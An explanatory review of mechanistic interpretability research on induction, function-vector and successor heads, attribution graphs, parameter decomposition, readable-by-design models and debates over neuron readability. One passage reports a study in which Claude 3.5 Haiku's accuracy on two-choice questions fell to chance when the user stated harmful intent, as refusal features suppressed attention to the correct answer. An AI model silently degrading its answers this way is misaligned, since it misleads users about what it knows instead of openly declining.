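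Interactions between heads may also be more complicated in larger models. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads back to the training examples that shaped them, compares how induction scores changed in two Pythia models. In the model with 14 million weights, the scores mostly moved in the same direction, by at most about 0.1. In the model with 160 million weights, some heads became much weaker while others became stronger, possibly compensating for the weaker ones.

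The mechanism may also be broader than "match and copy". *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows that the induction circuit counts only exact matches when its attention weights are large. At lower strengths, other tokens also affect the prediction, much as older language models gave some probability to words they hadn't seen in a given context. The hand-set circuit with a match strength of 2 similarly gave 29% of its attention to tokens that didn't match.

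### Few-shot learning and function-vector heads

Many people instead use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, where a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. After "hot, cold; big, small; fast," it should answer "slow". Induction heads might also explain this. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them with another candidate, function-vector heads, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights.

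A function vector is a summary of a task, such as "give the opposite", that researchers can extract from certain heads. Adding it to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without useful examples. To find the heads that carry it, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over prompts with correct examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and put the head's average output back in:

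FV score = p(right answer | shuffled examples, head's average output) − p(right answer | shuffled examples)

If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.10 after shuffled examples, and restoring a head's average output raises that to 0.25, the head scores 0.15.

Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly different heads. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score didn't overlap with the top 2% by function-vector score, and in the rest the overlap was 5% to 15%. But function-vector heads also tended to have fairly high induction scores, and vice versa, so an experiment that removes induction heads can also remove some function-vector heads.

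Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this by ablating induction heads and function-vector heads separately, each time leaving the top heads of the other type intact. On 19 few-shot tasks, ablating function-vector heads still hurt performance substantially. In models with more than a billion weights, ablating induction heads hurt performance about as little as ablating random heads. The two types mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

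The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the team selected them by their effect on answers to few-shot prompts but selected induction heads by where they attend in random text. The team measured the final effects on tasks not used for selection, so the result isn't circular, but heads chosen this way are still likely to matter more for few-shot learning. Leaving heads that do both jobs in place also makes it harder to tell how much their induction behaviour contributes. Neither problem explains why removing the other induction heads had so little effect in the larger models.

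Yin and Steinhardt also used Olsson and colleagues' measure, which is how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads reduced this advantage more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. So the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Induction heads help larger models use a long text to predict its later tokens, but they don't appear to be the main reason these models can learn a task from examples. The results for small models are harder to reconcile, because Yin and Steinhardt found that in models with fewer than 160 million weights, removing either type of head affected this measure no more than removing random heads, whereas Olsson and colleagues had found large effects in their own small models.

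Some function-vector heads may start out as induction heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the later function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which then fell. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They suggest that learning induction helps the heads learn the more complex mechanism. The heads may instead keep doing induction but take on other functions, which would also lower their induction scores. In either case, a label that fits a head early in training may not fit it later.

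How much a model relies on each type of head also depends on its design. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares a standard model with models that gain layers during training and models that apply the same layers repeatedly. The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the standard model did, both for few-shot learning and for predicting later tokens. But in all three, removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did.

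These findings weaken a common reason for treating the induction head as especially important. If few-shot learning in larger models depends mainly on function-vector heads, deriving the induction mechanism from weights doesn't explain how those models learn from examples. Yin and Steinhardt identified function-vector heads by their effects and did not derive how the heads' weights produce a summary of a task.

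### Successor heads as a test of weights

Successor heads provide better evidence that something readable recurs in the weights themselves. Gould and colleagues computed an output table for each head, again passing every token through the first MLP layer:

W_U W_OV MLP(W_E)

They then looked up tokens from eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, days, months and letters. A head passes the test for "Monday" if its table raises the logit of "Tuesday" more than that of any other day. It counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens.

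The team found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion weights, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2. Their test uses the weights directly to work out what a head would write, unlike the test on repeated random tokens, so it supports the claim that heads with understandable weights recur across models. But it compares "Tuesday" only with other days, not with the whole vocabulary, and it doesn't show when the head will attend to "Monday".

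Gould and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to study the successor head in Pythia-1.4B and found features that seem to represent the last digit of a number. One is active for "2", "32" and "172", and also for "February" and "second". If the head uses these features, swapping one for another should change its output in a predictable way. When they subtracted the feature for 5 from the representation of "fifth" and added the feature for 7, the head did favour "eighth".

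When the new digit was larger than the old one, such swaps worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. They usually failed when it was smaller, because the head is biased toward later items in a sequence and the features don't capture this bias. They also failed for days and letters. So the broad description of a successor head holds in many models, but the detailed account of how one works is clearly incomplete even in the model where the team developed it.

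### Small models trained on one task

One way to avoid the difficulty of large models is to train a tiny one on the same task and hope that it learns the same circuit. Adhikari's one-layer model with two heads perfectly solved a symbolic version of the indirect-object task with just six possible names. One head wrote roughly the sum of the two names' directions, and the other roughly their difference:

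(right + wrong) + (right − wrong) = 2 × right

The wrong name cancels out. A second model, with two layers of one head each, performed similarly but relied on composition. Removing the first layer's contribution to the second head's queries lowered accuracy by almost 100%, and removing its contribution to the keys lowered accuracy by about 27%.

Neither model's solution resembles the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small, and the two solutions differ from each other. Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models are more complicated because those models learn many tasks at once. That may be right, but the tiny models also had a much easier task. There were only 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all of them, so the models could have memorised the answers. The experiment does show that we can't infer which solution a larger model has learned from a readable solution in a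 small one.

### Circuit analysis in a 70-billion-weight model

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a large Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, answers multiple-choice questions labelled A to D. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time. A version with 7 billion weights did so only 26% of the time, about as often as guessing, so it did not show the behaviour they wanted to explain.

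The methods worked at this scale. In Chinchilla, 32 of the 5,120 heads and 13 of the 80 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter's logit. Patching in all 45 recovered nearly all of the model's performance. But these parts mostly carry out the last steps of the process, and the study did not examine how the model identifies the correct answer. Some results also remained puzzling, including the much smaller total effects of the two parts with the largest direct effects.

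The most interesting heads attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it. Lieberum and colleagues found that they could reduce each head's queries, keys and values to three dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions. The queries and keys seemed to encode a position in a list, so that a query for "the third item", for example, matches the key for C.

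An item's position in the list only partly explained the heads' behaviour when random letters replaced A, B, C and D. If the heads used position alone, the explanation should still have worked, because changing the letters doesn't change the order of the items. "Correct letter head" is therefore a good description on standard questions, but it leaves out other information the heads must use.

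## Estimating how much of a model such circuits explain

The easiest way to estimate how much of a model a circuit covers is to count weights. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream holds 768 numbers and each attention head works with 64, so a head's four matrices have 4 × 768 × 64 = 196,608 weights. Two heads, enough for a minimal induction circuit, have about 0.3% of the model's 124 million weights. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit have about 4%.

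| Part of GPT-2 small | Weights | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 MLP layers | 56.6 million | 46% |
| Token embeddings | 38.6 million | 31% |
| 144 attention heads | 28.3 million | 23% |
| Everything else | 0.9 million | 1% |

MLP layers hold two thirds of the weights in each block but a smaller share of the whole model, because embeddings take up much of a small model with a large vocabulary. A full explanation of all 144 heads would still leave out more than three quarters of the weights.

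The count is crude because it counts every weight in a circuit's heads as explained, although a head's label may describe less than half of what the head contributes, as with the successor head in Pythia-1.4B. It also treats all weights as equally important. Removing the induction heads from a small attention-only model eliminates almost all of its in-context learning, a much larger effect than their share of the weights would suggest.

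A measure based on predictions avoids the second problem. Researchers could keep only the parts they can explain, ablate the rest and see how much of the model's performance remains:

share explained = (L_baseline − L_explained) / (L_baseline − L_model)

Here L is the average loss. Suppose the full model has a loss of 3.0 nats per token and the explained parts alone reach 3.4. The explained parts then account for 90% of the improvement over a baseline of 7.0, from guessing by word frequency, but 60% of the improvement over a baseline of 4.0, from a simple model that looks only at the last two words. Even a high share could leave out what people most want to understand, because rarer abilities have little effect on average loss.

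### What a list of successes can establish

Suppose researchers picked n of a model's behaviours at random, looked for a circuit behind each and found one every time. If circuits can explain a share p of all the behaviours, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. The 95% lower bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Successes in a row | Lower bound on the share explicable |
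|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

One success is almost no evidence about the whole model. Ten would be surprisingly strong evidence if the circuits had been picked at random, but the published ones weren't. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of their models, which made the heads much easier to analyse. The indirect-object task has one right answer, fits a template and is easy for a small model. Merullo and colleagues chose their second task partly because it seemed to need a strategy similar to the one used for the indirect-object task.

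These choices make sense for developing a method, but the 74% lower bound doesn't apply to circuits chosen this way. If researchers tried 100 random behaviours and succeeded with ten, the lower bound would be between 5% and 6%. People rarely publish failed searches, so an outsider can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

It is also unclear what to count. Continuing repeated text could count as one behaviour or thousands, and the same circuit can pass one test and fail another. In the most useful studies for judging coverage, researchers try to explain everything of one kind, such as every head in a model or every prompt in a sample, and report how often they fail.

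### MLP layers, shared features and frozen attention

Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 numbers, called neurons, between its two matrices. Because of the curve, the layer can't be reduced to a single readable table, so people have to study the neurons one at a time. Early work found that many neurons responded to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap.

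Superposition can also spread features across attention heads. In a made-up example, two heads each write one number, and together they represent three features:

| Active feature | Head 1 writes | Head 2 writes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can check for a feature by multiplying the two outputs by that feature's row and adding the products. If B is active, the result is 1 for B and −0.5 for A and C. An MLP layer that sets negative numbers to zero then leaves only B. But someone studying head 1 alone couldn't tell B from C, and no single label would fit either head.

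The arrangement works as long as the features rarely occur together. If A and B are both active, each gives a result of only 0.5, and if all three are active, the outputs cancel completely. A list that assigns one job to each head would miss all three features. When researchers can't label a head, the computation may still be readable, because a single head may be the wrong unit to study.

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, avoid both problems by using learned features as their units. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLP layers with a network trained to imitate them using features that are rarely active. They then traced how features affect each other and the output, one prompt at a time. To make this tractable, they held the recorded attention patterns fixed. The influence of one feature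 on another then becomes a sum over paths, much as in the path expansion of a one-layer model.

Attribution graphs cover the part of the model that head circuits leave out, but they omit much of what head circuits explain. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a graph could show that information from "sat" raises the logit of "sat" at the end. It could not show why a head attended to "sat", which is the main thing the induction-head account explains. Lindsey and colleagues said the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This was their own judgement and the prompts weren't a random sample, but the figure includes the failures.

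Later work at Anthropic extended the method to attention. If f_m are the features at the current position, with strengths a_m, and g_n are those at an earlier position, with strengths b_n, the attention score is approximately

s = Σ_m Σ_n a_m b_n (f_mᵀ W_QK g_n)

Each term gives the contribution of one pair of features. The derivation of the induction head splits a score the same way, but it uses embeddings and one head's output instead of learned features.

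In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this approach to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, answered 129 two-choice questions. The model answered all of them correctly, but accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, when the researchers added a statement that the user intended harm. They found that harm-detection features on the key side combined with refusal features on the query side to lower attention to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

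This is a causal result in a commercial model, and it concerns why the heads attend where they do. But suppressing a refusal feature could also help in other ways, so the recovery doesn't prove that attention accounts for the whole effect. Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

### Replacing attention patterns with programs

Another approach is to try to explain every head in a model and count how many explanations work. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, did this for all 1,664 heads across GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B, Llama-3B and BERT (an older Google model that reads text in both directions). They showed a language model examples of where each head attended and asked it to write a Python program that predicts the attention pattern from the text alone. Producing all the programs cost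 about $150.

They scored each program by its overlap with the real pattern:

overlap = Σ min(real, predicted) / Σ max(real, predicted)

If a head's real attention fractions are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a program puts everything on the first token, the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or 54%. If the head puts 0.9 on the first token, the same program scores 82%. Many heads attend mostly to the first token by default, so this trivial program can score well on them.

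With the best program for each head, the mean overlap was 69% in GPT-2 small, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in Llama-3B. An appendix gives lower means of 61% and 67% for the first two. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 small, the best program had been written for a different head. Some programs may be general enough to describe many heads, as Hayes and colleagues suggest. But choosing the best match from a large library is also a kind of fitting, so a high overlap is not strong evidence that a program captures what determines where a head attends.

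A better test is to run the model with the programs in place of the real attention patterns. The team replaced the best-matched heads first. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) rose by as little as 16%, which corresponds to an increase in loss of about 0.15 nats. Programs of the wrong type raised perplexity by more than 1,000% within the first 5% to 10% of heads.

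The result looks less impressive when the programs are compared with deleting the heads (zero-ablation). In TinyLlama, deleting heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs until about a quarter had been replaced. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, replacing 30% to 40% of the heads with programs caused no significant loss, but deleting heads did about as well until roughly half were gone in GPT-2 small and about a third in TinyLlama. Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method almost completely captures the role of up to 30% to 40% of heads. These results don't support that conclusion for the heads that could be deleted, because a program that does nothing would pass the same test.

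Replacing heads with the programs works better than deleting them once the replacements include more important heads. In GPT-2 small and Llama-3B, replacement also gave lower perplexity than deletion at every level tested. This is evidence that the programs explain some of what the heads do, although the perplexity tests used the same collection of simple children's stories from which the programs were derived.

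The programs also replace only the attention pattern, while the original weights still determine what each head writes. A quarter of the heads in GPT-2 small is 36 heads, whose query and key matrices hold 3.5 million weights, or 2.8% of the model. The programs therefore explain much less of the model than "a quarter of the heads" suggests.

### Splitting the weight matrices into readable pieces

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead. It splits a matrix into many simple components, each of which reads one direction and writes another. For an input x, the matrix's output becomes

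y = Σ_c g_c (v_c · x) u_c

Component c reads the direction v_c and writes the direction u_c. The gate g_c turns the component on when it is needed and off otherwise. Components don't have to correspond to heads, so a computation spread over several heads is not a problem in principle.

A matrix can be split in endless ways, and most of the resulting pieces would be meaningless. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) selected components partly by how removing them affects the model's final output, but demonstrated the method only on a four-layer model. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tied each component to a feature in the model's activations and trained the components to reproduce the output of the matrix itself. On average, 32 components were active for each token.

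They tested whether the components were recognisable by giving a language model five texts, four of which activated one component while the fifth came from another. The language model had to find the odd one out, and would succeed 20% of the time by guessing:

| Model, one matrix in each | New method | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% |

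The earlier method failed completely on the two larger models, so this is progress on scale. But a single matrix is a small sample of a model with 8 billion weights, and a judge that is right 57% of the time often can't tell what a component's texts have in common.

The components also allowed more targeted edits. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the components most closely linked to a chosen feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones. But by the team's measure, the chosen feature still changed only about 5% as much as the others did.

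Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 matrices in GPT-2 small's attention and MLP layers and looked for the indirect-object mechanism. In one induction head, they found a query component that responds to names and a key component that responds to words following names. Removing this pair from the weights suppressed the induction pattern. They also found the link that carries information from duplicate-token and induction heads to an S-inhibition head. They had not used the circuit's labels in training, so these findings support the earlier account, and they describe part of it in terms of weights rather than activations.

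The components were sometimes too coarse. For example, the key component marks the word after any name, but the circuit needs only the word after "John". Several similar components are still only partly understood.

The full decomposition contains 442,368 components. If a person spent one minute checking each, the work would take about 7,400 hours, or three and a half years full-time. AI agents could do it much faster, but someone would still have to decide which components matter for a given question. The components also hold about a billion numbers, some 12 times as many as the matrices they replace. Despite its length, the description is easier to read than the matrices because its parts are labeled, as with the token-to-token tables of a one-layer model.

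### Models built to be readable

It may be easier to train a readable model than to explain an ordinary one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers in which almost every weight had to be zero, so each part could connect to only a few others. They then removed the parts that a simple task didn't need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar loss.

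One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Unlike most explanations of circuits in larger language models, this one covers MLP neurons as well as a head. But sparse models take far more computation to train than ordinary models of the same ability, and the team had not found a way to scale them up while keeping them readable.

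Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, made a smaller change. In an ordinary head, the numbers in the value vector can have any size, and each means little by itself. Oskin passed each number through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1, so that it could indicate how strongly a feature is present. Extra terms in training encouraged each of these numbers, or channels, to respond to few contexts and to be close to 0 or 1. Oskin left the output matrix unrestricted.

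An earlier design, which seemed more readable, forced each head to write directly in terms of tokens. The heads learned to produce the same output whatever the text, because a constant output that reflects how common each word is already lowers the loss. A constraint can therefore let researchers label every part of a model by making each part do almost nothing.

In five versions of the newer design, each with 125 million weights, between 44% and 62% of the channels became selective, rising to between 70% and 95% in the deepest layers. These versions performed about as well as an ordinary model. Oskin also combined one version with redesigned MLP layers. After "it was the best of times, it was the", this model produced "worst", and its MLP units combined a superlative detector with a negation detector.

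Oskin trained each version only once, so small differences in performance could be due to chance. When the readable heads were combined with the new MLP layers, channels in the early layers became constant. "Selective" is a weaker standard than "understood", since the few contexts a channel responds to can have nothing in common. In models designed for the purpose, 38% to 56% of the channels didn't meet even this weaker standard.

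These models show that a small model can be made readable without becoming much worse, which counts against the idea that good predictions require an unreadable mechanism. They don't show what ordinary training produces, because their training rewarded simple connections and so favoured simple circuits. An ordinary model has no such pressure and may solve the same task differently. Even Adhikari's two tiny models, trained on the same data with slightly different designs, learned different solutions.

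A readable model could still supply hypotheses to test on an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues began to do this by training maps between the activations of a sparse model and an ordinary model, so that a change to a readable feature in the sparse model could be carried over to the ordinary one. If these changes had the predicted effects across many tasks, the sparse model's circuits would be evidence about the ordinary model, but the early results cover only a few simple cases.

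### Are most neurons already readable?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that neurons in ordinary MLP layers are mostly readable as they are. If this is right, the largest gap in the coverage of head circuits would look much less daunting. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped write *Zoom In*, which had presented neurons that respond to unrelated things as a serious obstacle.

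The essay says much of the early evidence was misread. *Zoom In* described an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as though stored there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says no later layer reads that combination. Many other odd mixtures seem to come from neurons extending a pattern step by step. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

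In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. About 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Much of the rise may come from better tools and newer models, or from a change in what counts as one job. Cammarata says the estimate depends on where one sets such thresholds and is only a rough guide.

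Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which divides its MLP layers into many "experts" and uses only a few for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one function or one that mattered far more than the rest.

They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron they tested. Given only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a lenient test, because few random passages resemble whatever activates a given neuron. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulated activations undid 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

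inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous forum post, extended the ablation test to 23 open models. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number it needed was about 20 times as high. So the account of any one prediction may get longer with size, even if a larger share of the model is idle.

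Understanding most neurons doesn't translate directly into understanding most predictions, because a prediction can depend on many neurons. Suppose a prediction depends on 20 neurons and people have a 90% chance of understanding each one, independently of the others. They would then understand all 20 only 12% of the time. With a 97% chance for each, they would understand all 20 in 54% of cases. Requiring all 20 is a harsh standard, since failing to understand one neuron may hardly matter, and the real chances aren't independent.

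Work at Anthropic supports part of Cammarata's case by looking at what neurons write as well as what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responded to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. It added "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist.

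They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are spread across many neurons but still readable. If so, much of a model might be understandable even if it contains few small circuits like the induction head. That would support the general hope behind circuit research but weaken the usual coverage claim, that a few named parts explain each behaviour.

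*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, cites two other researchers who were much less convinced by Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand under 0.01% of how the best models work.

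Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could both be right. Cammarata estimates how many neurons have a function that someone could recognise on inspection, whereas Hilton estimates how much of the workings people understand now. Someone could recognise every component in a radio and still not know how it picks out a station. The two would disagree about how hard it is to get from recognisable parts to an account of how they work together. Neither number measures that difficulty, and the most direct evidence about it would come from testing predictions about a random sample of a model's behaviour.

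### Whether to keep aiming for a full explanation

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue against the whole programme in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They say that years of work have produced little practical insight, and that this was predictable because large neural networks are complex systems, which people usually study through higher-level patterns rather than by tracking every part. In their view, compressing an enormous model into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would lose important details. They recommend working from the top down, starting with how a model represents broad concepts.

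The evidence from small models partly supports them. Even for the one-head models of Gross and colleagues, the short explanation left out details that a strong proof of accuracy needed. But the argument about compression applies mainly to holding a whole model in mind. Engineers maintain programs that no one person has read in full by looking up the relevant part when something goes wrong. A searchable account of a model could be useful in the same way if people could find the relevant parts reliably, but backup heads and omitted inputs show how easily they can miss some.

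Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also changed direction, though for more practical reasons. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe a move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well. They want to measure progress by results on concrete tasks. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda likewise argues for tasks on current models that can show whether a method helps. This standard doesn't require a circuit, so a simpler method that detects a problem just as well would count as equally good.

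Anthropic's team, which had done much of the work on induction heads and attribution graphs, described a similar shift in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into readable components, but now gives priority to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Tools that work now are also needed more urgently, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning and people have to investigate cases where models have misbehaved.

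These decisions are evidence about what experienced teams expect to achieve soon, not about what is eventually possible. A team can reasonably set aside a goal it still thinks is reachable if other work has become more urgent. Anthropic published Shone and Dunlap's encouraging results on neurons only ten days before Lindsey announced the change. Still, both teams had strong reasons to want full explanations and had spent years working on them. If they had been close to explaining most of a large model, they would have had much less reason to change direction.

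*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from the team behind the weight-sparse transformers, defends the original goal. It argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is happening in a model, and that researchers have been finding simpler and more faithful circuits. The sparse models are good evidence of that progress, but the team made its circuits simpler by changing how it trained the models, so the improvement doesn't automatically carry over to the large models already in use.
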